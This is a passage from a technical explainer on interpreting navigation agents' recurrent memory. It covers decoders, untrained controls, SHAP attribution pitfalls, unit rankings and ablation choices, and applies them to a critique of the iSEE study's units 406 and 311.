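Adding only half of each correction limits how much any single tree can fit the decoder to quirks of the training data. XGBoost also divides each group's total error by slightly more than the number of samples in the group, which shrinks corrections based on few samples. In practice the trees have several levels and can use a different unit at each, so the rule for one unit can depend on the value of another.

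Trees work well with GRU units. A threshold depends only on the order of a unit's values, so the flattening of tanh at long range does little harm until the differences become tiny. However, trees extrapolate poorly. Their predictions stay constant beyond the highest and lowest thresholds, so a decoder fitted in rooms 5 m across cannot predict a distance of 12 m.

### Untrained controls and disabled sensors

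A decoder can score well even if training did not put the distance into the agent's memory, because random weights also pass sensor readings into memory. Researchers therefore build a control agent of the same design with random weights, run it along the same paths and fit a new decoder to its memory. The difference between the trained and untrained scores is what training added.

A GRU's memory is all zeros when an episode begins and takes some steps to settle. Start distance is always small during those steps, so any decoder can use the unsettled memory to predict a small distance. Because this happens in both trained and untrained networks, comparing the two also removes most of the effect.

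To find out where the distance information comes from, researchers disable one sensor and repeat the test. They can replace its reading with noise, a constant or the first reading of the episode. Noise removes the information but also feeds random numbers into the memory at every step, which may damage signals that do not depend on the sensor. Freezing the goal reading at its first value would keep the initial distance D and remove only the later updates. A start distance computed from changing goal readings would then disappear, while one computed from the agent's own turns and steps should remain.

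### What the iSEE agents' memories contained

Dwivedi and colleagues decoded the memories of four trained agents. Two had learned PointNav and two ObjectNav, and for each task one agent processed its images with a ResNet, a deep image network, and the other with a much smaller convolutional network. Each had an untrained counterpart. The released recordings come from iTHOR, a simulator of single furnished rooms. The PointNav agents also went through the test with noise in place of their GPS reading. Their results were as follows:

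| PointNav agent | Goal distance decodable? | Start distance decodable? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, sensor working | Yes | Yes |
| Untrained, sensor working | Yes | No |
| Trained, sensor replaced with noise | No | No |

The results for goal distance are what we would expect if the memory just copied it from the input. Training may have changed how the memory stores goal distance, but decodability alone is not evidence that it did.

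Start distance is more interesting because it could be decoded only from the trained agents, and the sensor never reports it. Training evidently added something, but not necessarily start distance itself, because a decoder can compute that from the initial goal distance D, the current goal distance R_t and the angle at the goal, as shown earlier. A random GRU passes along R_t but probably loses D quickly, because its update gates tend to lie around 0.5 and each unit keeps only about half of its old value at every step. Training could have taught the network to hold D for a whole episode, and the decoder could then have computed start distance, much as Dwivedi and colleagues suspected.

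Even on winding exploratory paths, a decoder can make a decent guess at start distance from only D, the distance between start and goal, and R_t, the current distance to the goal, because start distance has to lie between |D - R_t| and D + R_t. Such a decoder would give the same answer whenever D and R_t are the same, regardless of the angle at the goal between the start and the agent. A sharper test would therefore compare moments of an episode that have the same goal distance but different start distances. If the predictions follow the true start distances there, the memory must also contain information about the angle.

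In the iSEE ObjectNav agents, start distance was barely easier to decode than in the untrained controls. These agents see only images and the name of the target, so they would have had to track their own movement to encode start distance. Agents that receive their position relative to the start, such as those in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, can compute the distance from that input. Finding it in their memory would be unsurprising, as would finding goal distance in a PointNav agent. The iSEE agents are a fairer test of whether training leads an agent to encode start distance without being given it, although with 59 episodes the decoder could have missed a modest signal.

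### Position in mazes and cities

Decoding of this kind was done before iSEE. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents to find a goal in 3D mazes, then tested how well a linear decoder could identify the agent's location. They divided the small mazes into 50 locations, the I-shaped maze into 77 and the large ones into 135, so random guessing would be correct at most 2% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The agent in the last column had two stacked LSTM layers, received its own velocity, previous action and previous reward as inputs, and learned to predict depth from its memory as a side task.

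| Maze | Agent without memory | Plain LSTM agent | Stacked LSTM agent with depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 64.3 | 88.6 | 95.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 55.6 | 80.4 | 94.0 |
| Small, goal moves between episodes | 51.8 | 51.1 | 85.5 |
| Large, goal moves between episodes | 30.0 | 33.4 | 72.4 |
| I-shaped maze | 42.2 | 87.8 | 62.3 |

The agent without memory is another useful control. Its features depend on the current image alone, yet they gave the right location 64.3% of the time in the small maze. The layout never changed, so the image network could learn what each place looks like. In the small maze with a moving goal, the plain LSTM agent did no better than this, at 51.1%. A study that compared that figure only with the chance level of 2% would have greatly overstated what the agent's memory contributed.

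Scores in the game mostly rose with decoding accuracy, but not in the I-shaped maze. There, position could be decoded more accurately from the plain LSTM agent, but the stacked agent with depth prediction earned more reward, 269 points against 203. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that because the opposite arms of this maze look almost the same and call for the same turns, a good policy can treat them alike and does not need the agent's exact position. They tested location in a familiar maze, not distance from the start, but distance can also become harder to decode as the agent gets better.

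The result was weaker for the city agents in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018), which travelled through London, Paris and New York using Google Street View photographs. Each goal was given as a list of numbers based on its distances to fixed landmarks, so the agent had to work out which way to go. The decoders were small neural networks with 128 hidden units, fitted to the 256 units of the LSTM that handled the goal and the local geography.

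The decoders recovered the agent's position from that memory, with some noise, on a grid of 100 m squares. They did much worse on the direction of the goal relative to the agent, with an average error of about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. A neural network might have computed the direction if the memory had contained precise positions for both the agent and the goal. The agents still reached goals kilometres away, and the number of steps they took grew in proportion to the straight-line distance. Part of the explanation may be that a second LSTM, which Mirowski and colleagues did not decode, chose the actions.

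### Position that a training objective put there

The ForageWorld agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues allow a more direct test of where a decodable position comes from. Their reward depends only on health, food, water and energy. They see a 9 by 11 window of a 96 by 96 arena. Their GRU has 512 units. The main version was also trained on a side task, predicting the agent's displacement from its start through a small extra output.

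The researchers then fitted a separate linear decoder for each time offset. From the memory at one step, these decoders recovered the agent's displacement from the start at that step. They also recovered its displacement 50 to 100 steps in the past or future better than a baseline built on average movement. Decoding position relative to the agent's own body did no better than chance. Cutting 90% of the network's connections during training made the displacement easier to decode.

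Removing the side task made a bigger difference. When agents learned from the survival reward alone, their displacement could not be decoded above chance. They did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, although their movement patterns looked much the same. Both versions had the same network design and reward, so this control isolates the effect of the side task better than an untrained network could. The result also supports the expectation that training on a reward that does not depend on the start position will not produce a code for it, at least not one that a linear decoder can read.

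Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the decoding of future positions as a sign of planning, but this interpretation needs caution because the current displacement already gives a rough forecast. An agent cannot get very far in 50 steps, and these agents spend about a quarter of their time asleep in place. The side task trains the memory to hold the current displacement, which makes such forecasts possible. The baseline accounts for average movement, but not for habits that make some movements easier to predict than others.

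### Progress measured by the clock

Robotics researchers have started to use similar decoders as alarms. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They fitted linear decoders to its internal activity on successful runs to predict task progress, defined as the share of the run's time remaining, which falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last.

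The decoder reached an R² of 0.83 on successful runs. A decoder fitted in the same way to PaliGemma, the image-and-text model on which π0.5 builds, reached 0.69. PaliGemma serves as the untrained control here, and its score shows that most of the decodable progress was available before the model learned any robot actions. The problem of the straight run also applies to this label. When every run succeeds at a steady pace, the time left, the steps taken and the state of the objects on the table change together, so we cannot tell from an R² of 0.83 which of them the decoder uses.

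Failed runs separate elapsed time from task progress, much as detours separate start distance from goal distance. When the robot drops an object, time passes but the task makes no progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues raised an alarm when decoded progress fell too far behind the average schedule. In simulation, the alarm score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the schedule depends on elapsed time, so even a decoder with a constant output would trigger the alarm on a long enough run. The model's internal activity must still contribute to the result, because the same scoring rule gave results as low as 61% with decoders applied to other models' activity. On a real robot, performance varied a great deal by task. When the robot poured coffee beans, the score for picking out failed moments was 26%, worse than chance.

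### Steering well with little decodable distance

*LCLA* (Subedi, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that share the same final layers. The teacher receives the goal's exact position relative to the robot and the positions of obstacles, and turns them into 256 numbers from which the final layers choose wheel speeds. The student receives a camera image and an instruction such as "navigate to the chair", and learns to produce similar numbers for the same final layers. Neither has a recurrent memory, so the comparison concerns only the current distance to the goal.

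Linear decoders, tested on separate episodes from a total of 53,556 states, recovered goal distance from the teacher with an R² of 1.000, but from the student with an R² near zero. For the teacher, the error in goal direction was 0.03 degrees. When the teacher's and student's lists were passed through the shared final layers, the steering directions agreed in 84.3% of states, but the wheel speeds correlated only loosely (0.56 and 0.60). In the training room, the student reached its target in 90.4% of attempts, compared with 97.7% for the teacher.

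The teacher's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The teacher's input contains the goal's coordinates, and a linear decoder could probably recover an accurate length from a random network of the same size given that input. Subedi and colleagues did not report an untrained control. The student's score does not prove that distance is absent, because the probes were linear and the nonlinear final layers might use distance in a form the probes would miss.

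Still, the student manages well without an easily readable distance, partly because, unlike a PointNav agent, it never has to decide when to stop. An episode ends automatically once the robot is within 1.5 m of the object and roughly facing it.

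## Ranking the units and reading the top ones

We can't tell from a good decoder score which of the 512 units the decoder relied on. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore scored each unit by its share of the decoder's predictions, then looked at the top-scoring units. In one of their PointNav agents, the activation of the top unit for goal distance rose as the agent neared the goal, as they had hoped, but that of the top unit for start distance hardly changed. We need to know how the scores work to interpret this odd result.

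### Dividing up a prediction

The scores are SHAP values, which build on an older idea from game theory. When several players earn a payoff together, the Shapley value divides it among them according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to predictions. Here the players are the units, and the payoff is the gap between the decoder's prediction at one moment and its average prediction. The calculation starts from the average, reveals the values of the units one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change depends on which values are already known, it averages over every possible order:

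```
φ_i = (1/M!) × sum over all orderings R of [ f(P ∪ {i}) - f(P) ]
```

M is the number of units, P is the set of units that come before unit i in the ordering R, and f(S) is the decoder's prediction using only the units in the set S.

Suppose a decoder of start distance uses two units, A and B. It predicts 2.0 m with neither unit known, 2.6 m with only A, 3.0 m with only B and 4.0 m with both.

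| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2.6 - 2.0 = 0.6 m | 4.0 - 2.6 = 1.4 m |
| B, then A | 4.0 - 3.0 = 1.0 m | 3.0 - 2.0 = 1.0 m |
| Average | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |

The two credits add up to 2.0 m, the whole gap between 2.0 m and 4.0 m. A alone accounts for 0.6 m and B alone for 1.0 m. The remaining 0.4 m appears only when both are known, and averaging splits it equally between them.

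Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive way to assign credit that has these three properties. The credits sum to the prediction. If a model changes so that a unit contributes more, the unit's credit does not fall. A unit that never changes the prediction gets zero credit. This last property, called missingness, matters for the nearly constant unit below.

### What trees do with an unknown unit

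A decision tree needs a value for every unit it tests, so f(S) needs a rule for the unknown ones. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues follow the matching branch when the tree tests a known unit. When the unit is unknown, they average the results from both branches, weighting each branch by its share of the training samples. The tree below gives exactly the predictions in the example if a quarter of the samples end in each cell and both units are high at the moment in question.

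| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| A low | 0.8 m | 2.0 m |
| A high | 1.2 m | 4.0 m |

With only A known, the calculation averages 1.2 and 4.0 and gets 2.6 m. With only B known, it averages 2.0 and 4.0 and gets 3.0 m. With neither known, it averages all four cells and gets 2.0 m.

With 512 units there are 2^512 possible sets S, roughly a 1 followed by 154 zeros, which is too many to run this walk for each one. Lundberg and colleagues instead send all the sets down the tree at once and track what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. The number of steps then grows with the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth. Dwivedi and colleagues used trees of depth 10, which have at most 1,024 leaves, so each tree takes on the order of 100,000 steps per sample. The result is exact, which Dwivedi and colleagues give as one reason for choosing boosted trees over other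 decoders.

The rule for unknown units affects the ranking when units are correlated. The rule above is called path-dependent. The alternative, called interventional, fills in unknown units with values from other samples, which breaks the link between known and unknown units. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) sums up the difference as being true to the data or true to the model. Suppose a decoder predicts 4 m when A and B are both high and 0 m otherwise. Both units are high in 40% of samples, both are low in 40%, and they disagree in 10% each way. At a moment when both are high, the credits are:

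| Rule for unknown units | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests A first | 1.8 m | 0.6 m |
| Path-dependent, tree tests B first | 0.6 m | 1.8 m |
| Interventional | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

The two trees make the same prediction for every input, but path-dependent SHAP gives three times as much credit to whichever unit the tree tests first. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes this inconsistency and says the path-dependent version is still the most widely used because it is fast. Lundberg and colleagues' software also uses this version by default. The definition in the iSEE appendix matches it, so the order of tests in the trees may have influenced the iSEE rankings.

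### Reading a beeswarm plot

Each SHAP value measures one unit's contribution to the decoder's prediction at one moment. To rank the units, Dwivedi and colleagues averaged the absolute values over their validation data, about 20,000 samples from 42 episodes that they had not used to fit the decoder. This average doesn't distinguish a unit that shifts every prediction by 0.1 m from one that shifts only a tenth of them by 1 m, since both score 0.1 m.

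A beeswarm plot shows how each unit affects the prediction. Each row is a unit, with the highest-scoring unit at the top, and each dot is one moment. Dots to the right of the centre line show that the unit raised the prediction, and dots to the left show that it lowered it. The colour shows whether the unit's own value was high or low. Dwivedi and colleagues illustrate the plot with an ObjectNav decoder that predicts whether the target is in view. High values of unit 10 lie on the right and low values on the left, so the unit's value rises when the target is visible. Unit 477 has the reverse pattern. In a plot for goal distance, a unit that rises as the agent gets closer has its high values on the left, because they lower the predicted distance. If both colours appear on both sides, the unit's effect is not a simple rise or fall, or it depends on the values of other units.

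The standard software scales the colours in these plots separately for each unit, so a unit that varies by 0.0001 shows the same range of colours as one that swings from -1 to 1. Seeing whether a unit changes appreciably requires plotting its activity.

### What a high rank does not show

SHAP values explain the decoder, which is not part of the agent. Researchers sometimes explain a complex model by training trees to reproduce its outputs. The iSEE trees instead learned to predict a distance taken from the simulator, and the fit did not use the agent's choices. Dwivedi and colleagues themselves warn that SHAP does not imply causality.

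A high rank also doesn't show that a unit made the predictions more accurate. The formula measures how far a unit moves a prediction, whether or not the prediction gets closer to the true distance. Suppose a unit has a slightly different value in each training episode. The trees can use it to tell the episodes apart and predict the typical start distance of each. In new episodes, the unit would then move predictions more or less at random but still have large SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues offer a variant that divides up the decoder's error instead of its output, which would show that such a unit doesn't reduce the error.

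Near-identical units can also distort the ranking. They are common in a recurrent memory because all the units receive the same inputs. If the trees use several of them equally, those units split the credit, and *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes how this can push an important quantity down the ranking. For example, if 20 similar units encode the goal distance and together get 2 m of credit, each gets 0.1 m, so a single unrelated unit with 0.15 m ranks above all of them.

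Boosted trees often do the opposite and give one copy most of the credit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace this to each tree correcting the errors of earlier trees. The first tree chooses between two nearly identical features based on a tiny numerical difference. It then removes part of their shared signal from the errors, and what is left fits the chosen feature slightly better than the other, so later trees tend to choose it again. In simulations with five equally important features, correlated at 0.9, the largest feature's share of the credit kept growing as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged the SHAP values of independently trained models. On a breast cancer dataset, averaging raised the stability of the ranking across repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect.

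Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can reflect the model it explains, stay the same after retraining and also put every feature in a definite order. If two features are interchangeable, retraining with a new random seed reverses their order half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features.

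Boosting would concentrate the credit on a few units even if many carried information about the target, which puts one of the iSEE findings in doubt. Dwivedi and colleagues saw the scores drop sharply after the first few units and took this as a sign that few units matter. They describe the PointNav agent's representation of its target as sparse, with 5 of 512 units. But the agent's sensor reading of the target enters the memory at every step, so it probably reaches many units.

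A unit can also get credit for information that another unit already supplies. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which unit 1 feeds unit 2, unit 2 feeds unit 3, and the target depends only on unit 3. Each link adds one part of new variance, so the units individually explain 1, 2 and 3 parts of the target's variance. Once unit 3 is known, the others add nothing. Averaging over all six orders in which the units can be added still gives them credits of 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. Such chains are likely in a GRU, where units feed each other at every step.

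The opposite error is also possible. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which a feature that matters for a prediction gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, while one that does not matter gets a nonzero value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that fixing such problems makes the method more complex, for example by requiring causal reasoning.

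### Ranking by correlation or tuning curve

The simplest alternative is to compute each unit's correlation with the distance. This needs no decoder, but it only detects straight-line relationships. A unit that is active at 2 m and quiet at 0 m and 4 m may have a correlation near zero, but its tuning curve would show the peak at 2 m. To draw this curve, researchers divide the distances into bins, for example half a metre wide, and plot the unit's average activity in each bin.

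Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. They averaged each neuron's activity for every value of a grammatical attribute, such as past and present tense, and added up the absolute differences between each pair of averages. For distance, bins replace the tenses, so a unit with averages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three bins scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8.

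Correlation ignores scale, so a unit that varies by only 0.0001 can correlate perfectly with distance, but its difference score would be close to zero. When start distance and goal distance change together, neither score can show which one a unit encodes unless researchers compare only moments with about the same goal distance.

Antverg and Belinkov compared their decoder-free score with two decoder-based rankings over 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In some cases, a decoder given the neurons in a deliberately bad order predicted better than a different decoder given its own best order. High prediction accuracy from the top-ranked neurons may therefore reflect a good decoder more than a good ranking. They also modified the top neurons and recorded how often this changed only the intended attribute of a word, such as a verb's tense. For English tense, the decoder-free ranking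 came close to its best result with 30 neurons, while a ranking based on a linear decoder's weights needed 50 to 60 for a similar result. The models they studied process text and have no recurrent memory, but this advantage is a good reason to try the simple score on a navigation agent too.

### Ranking with a sparse linear decoder

A sparse decoder is limited to k units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such decoders to locate neurons in language models that respond to particular features of a text, such as whether it is in French. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. To find the best unit for a distance, a researcher would fit a straight line from each unit's activation to the distance and compare the R² scores on new episodes.

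Raising k shows how many units the distance is spread over. If one unit scores almost as well as all 512, it holds the distance in a form that a linear layer can use. If the score climbs slowly, the distance is spread over many units. If the score jumps at k = 2, the distance may come from a pair, such as a unit that stores the initial goal distance D and one that tracks R_t.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size, from 130,816 pairs among 512 units to about 22 million groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the provably best group when the group size, k, is small. For larger k, they fit a decoder, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer neurons each time. Earlier researchers penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Wijmans and colleagues used a sparse decoder to narrow the collision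 signals in their blind agents down to ten units.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the result depends on the contrasts in the data. A decoder trained to tell politicians' names from random words may find a neuron for people in general, because almost none of the random words are about other people. Similarly, if start distance and elapsed time rise together in the recordings, the best single unit for start distance may actually track elapsed time.

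### Ranking by silencing

The third alternative, and the only one that involves the agent's behaviour, is to fix one unit's value, run the agent again, and rank the units by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Hawes and Nolan did this in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, with a 512-neuron agent that has to stop in a reward zone on a track. They cut the signal from one neuron to the rest of the memory, left its connection to the output intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved along the track. The neurons that moved it most were often not the ones most correlated with location, and neurons with similar activity along the track could differ markedly in their effect. Scaling the output of fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen by this score, shifted the stopping place predictably. This took more neurons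 when they were chosen by their contribution to the network's main patterns of activity.

Silencing units one at a time can miss important ones. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a very small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 barely affected the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. They then silenced neurons in many random combinations and calculated Shapley values with the game score as the payoff, and neuron 0 had the highest value. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used the same approach on an image classifier, with accuracy as the payoff. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy.

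These Shapley values have the same formula as SHAP values but describe the network instead of a decoder. Estimating them takes a lot of computation. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders, which for 512 units would mean about 512,000 altered agents, each run through many episodes. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation with a sampling method that quickly detects the neurons with the largest values. Silencing a unit also doesn't show what it encodes, since the agent may fail because it has lost the goal's direction rather than its distance.

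The table compares the rankings and what each would make of a unit that varies by only 0.0001.

| Ranking | What earns a high place | A unit that varies by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on boosted trees | Moving the decoder's prediction | Can come first |
| Correlation | Following the distance in a straight line | Can come first |
| Differences between bin averages | Changing a lot with distance | Close to the bottom |
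| Sparse linear decoder | Predicting the distance with few other units | Low, unless very large weights are allowed |
| Silencing with the unit's own average | Changing the agent's behaviour | Close to the bottom |

### Units 406 and 311

The PointNav agent used the smaller of the two image networks and reached its goal in 87.8% of attempts, with an SPL of 0.712. The top unit for goal distance was 406. In an episode that Dwivedi and colleagues plotted, its activation was negative when the agent was about 2 m from the goal and rose considerably as the agent came closer. They concluded that the unit is negatively correlated with goal distance. A unit that only copied the sensor reading r with a negative weight would do the same, since tanh(-0.5 r) is -0.76 at 2 m and -0.24 at half a metre. Unit 406 is therefore a plausible goal-distance unit, but the plotted episode can't show whether it does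 more than repeat the agent's input.

Unit 311 ranked first for start distance. In the same episode, its activity stayed almost constant while the agent walked, although Dwivedi and colleagues had expected it to follow the agent's progress. Its variance over all the validation episodes was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹. Other units near the top of the ranking for start distance were also nearly constant. Unit 406, which ranked first for goal distance, came 11th for start distance.

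Dwivedi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Unit 311 may change by amounts too small to see next to the other units, or it may not encode start distance by itself, and the decoder may combine it with units that follow the goal distance, such as 406. They also say that iSEE in its current form cannot explain how several units together predict a quantity.

### What the decoder could have used

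The published numbers allow some inference about these explanations, though not an experimental test. A strictly constant unit would have a SHAP value of zero by the missingness property, because no threshold can divide its values into two groups and so no tree would split on it. Combining it with unit 406 would not help, because adding a constant to a goal-distance signal gives the trees no new information. The decoder must therefore have used the small variation in unit 311, whose standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.00007.

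Trees can split on differences of this size. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers with magnitudes between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a range of 0.00007 contains more than 1,000 different values. The small variation could be an ordinary signal compressed by the tanh. If the sum that enters the tanh stays near -5, the output is about -0.9999, and a change of 0.4 in the sum moves the output by only 0.00007. This compression preserves the order of the values, and tree splits depend only on that order.

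The agent, however, can barely use variation this small. With a weight of 1 in the action layer, a change of 0.00007 in unit 311 changes the odds between two actions by 0.007%. Changing the odds by 10% would take a weight of about 1,360. The same limit applies where the unit feeds the gates and candidates of other units. Its average value can still matter, but only by adding the same amount to the action scores at every step.

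The small variation could reflect the initial goal distance D, in which case the decoder could still have combined unit 311 with a goal-distance unit. It could also reflect elapsed time, because the memory needs some steps to settle at the start of an episode. A deviation of only 0.0015 at the first step of each episode, with none afterwards, would produce a variance of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, though settling over tens of steps would be more useful to the decoder. The unit may also differ slightly between rooms or episodes, which could have helped the trees memorise the training data.

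Dwivedi and colleagues released recordings and code that other researchers could use to check which explanation is right. Fitting and evaluating one decoder took 8 seconds on a single graphics card.

| Check | Result that would settle something |
|---|---|
| Round all activations to three decimals and refit | If start distance is still as easy to decode, the tiny variation was not needed |
| Remove unit 311 and refit | If the score on new episodes stays the same, the unit held nothing that other units lacked |
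| Remove every nearly constant unit and refit | If the score falls only now, several of these units held the same information |
| Correlate unit 311 with elapsed time | A strong correlation would make it a clock |
| Correlate unit 311 with D across episodes | A strong correlation would support the combination with goal-distance units |
| Refit 25 times with different random seeds and settings | If another unit often comes first, the rank of 311 was an accident of the fit |

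Subtracting each unit's average before rounding would be wise. Otherwise, a unit whose value lies on a rounding boundary would jump between two values 0.001 apart, and rounding would amplify its tiny variation instead of removing it.

According to the abstract of the iSEE paper, navigation agents encode "progress from the initial spawn location", but according to its conclusion, PointNav agents encode progress toward the target. The evidence on individual units fits the conclusion better. Boosted trees could decode start distance from the trained PointNav agents, so the abstract is right if "encode" means only that. But the unit the trees relied on most varies too little to steer the agent, and unit 406, which does vary, tracks distance to the goal.

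### Why the two rankings overlap

Dwivedi and colleagues also found that 6 of the top 50 units for start distance were among the top 50 for goal distance, which is about what chance would produce. Two random lists of 50 units out of 512 share 50 × 50 / 512 = 4.9 units on average, and they share six or more about one time in three.

Unit 406's rank is harder to attribute to chance, because a unit picked in advance would land in the top 11 of 512 only about 2% of the time by chance. The rank would make sense if the decoder calculated start distance from goal-distance readings. That calculation needs the current goal distance, so a unit that encodes only goal distance would also count as important for decoding start distance. Unit 406 may have ranked 11th rather than first because the decoder also used similar units, or because it relied more on other information, such as elapsed time.

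The two lists may share six units by chance, but the agent's performance dropped drastically when Dwivedi and colleagues removed only those six.

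## Testing whether the agent uses the units

Researchers usually test whether an agent uses a unit by ablating it, the silencing described earlier as a way to rank units. Dwivedi and colleagues ablated the six units that ranked high for both distances. How much the resulting drop in performance proves depends on the value they substituted for the units' activations and on which other units they ablated for comparison.

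### Why a decodable distance may go unused

A unit affects behaviour only through its outgoing weights, and these may be zero. A copying unit with no outgoing weights would let a decoder read the goal distance almost perfectly, and the agent would behave exactly the same without it. Large weights don't guarantee an effect either, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores:

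```
p(a) = exp(score(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(score(b))
```

If a unit has a weight of 0.7 on all four actions, a value of 0.5 adds 0.35 to every score. This doesn't change the action probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Two units can also cancel each other if they hold the same goal distance and have weights of 0.7 and -0.7 on the stop action. Removing only one of them would then change when the agent stops, even though together they contribute nothing.

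Other networks often contain information they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that later layers may never use a property that a decoder finds in earlier ones. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues tested whether networks use such properties in 2021 by removing a property from a network's activity and measuring the effect on its output. How well a decoder could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a task closer to navigation, maze solving by a recurrent network. Linear decoders could read features of the problem from the network's memory, but removing the directions they relied on had about as little effect as removing random ones.

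Decoders can also miss information that a model uses, so a poor decoder score does not prove that the agent ignores a unit. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activity at the objects' positions changed the count, although decoders recovered little count information there. In the final layer, decoders read the count well, but swapping had no effect.

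### What to put in a unit's place

No value of a unit stands for "no information", so any value an ablation substitutes has a meaning of its own. For example, suppose an agent on a straight 10 m run has the copying unit tanh(0.1 R_t) and stops when the unit falls to 0.02, its value 0.2 m from the goal. The table shows the effect of several replacements at the start of the run and the behaviour each should produce.

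| Replacement | Value at 10 m | Distance with that value | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 10 m | Stops 0.2 m from the goal |
| Zero | 0 | 0 m | Stops at the first step |
| Mean over the run | 0.43 | 4.6 m | Never stops |
| Value from another run, 8 m from its goal | 0.66 | 8 m | Stops when the other run reached its goal |
| Half the true value | 0.38 | 4 m | Stops 0.4 m from the goal |
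| Value for 0.1 m, set at a chosen step | 0.01 | 0.1 m | Stops at that step |

Setting the unit to zero and setting it to its mean both reduce the success rate to 0, but for opposite reasons, which only the episode lengths can distinguish. Either result would show that the agent, as trained, needs something from the unit, but not that it needs distance information.

The two replacements also differ in size. For a unit with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change per step is:

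```
replace with zero:                       μ² + σ²
replace with the mean:                   σ²
replace with a value from another run:   2σ²   (if the runs are unrelated)
```

For the copying unit these are 0.24, 0.05 and 0.10. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same difference for language models, where replacing a component with zero removes both its average and its variation, while replacing it with its mean removes only the variation. The difference matters for nearly constant units such as 311. Replacing unit 311 with its mean changes it by about 0.00007, so the outcome is predictable. Replacing it with zero could do real damage if its average is far from zero, but the damage would come from losing a constant that the rest of the network is tuned to, so it would not be evidence about start distance.

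*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions another replacement value, the constant that minimises the network's loss. For a navigation agent, this would be the constant that keeps success highest, so any remaining drop in success must come from losing the variation in the unit's value. The choice of value matters most when a test replaces a large part of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros, means and values from other inputs gave results within seven points of each other when they replaced the parts that a prediction depended on. When the test kept those parts and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs.

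A more selective ablation removes only what a unit remembers. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) used it on a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. At each step, the researchers set the previous value of a block of memory to zero and let the network recompute the block from the latest input and the rest of the memory. Doing this to the 59 blocks they had classified as holding planned paths cut the solve rate by 57.6%. In a GRU, the same operation would distinguish copying units from storing units. The copying unit described earlier would barely change, from 0.462 to 0.454 at 5 m, while a unit that stores the initial goal distance D would lose it at once.

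### Values from another episode

Replacing a unit's value with one from another episode is less likely than setting it to zero to push the network into a state it never normally reaches, because the unit does take that value in practice. If the agent then behaves as though it were in the other episode, the unit carries information that the agent acts on. The two moments should match in everything except the distance being tested, because otherwise the new value may also reflect a different heading or elapsed time.

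A null result is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the state of a grid from a language model that was moving through it. It then replaced the model's activity, one layer at a time, with activity from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different cell. The model's next action never changed in 456 attempts. The paper suggests that the information is spread over many layers, so the untouched layers restore it. In a control where the action should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases, but this adds little because none of the other swaps changed the action either.

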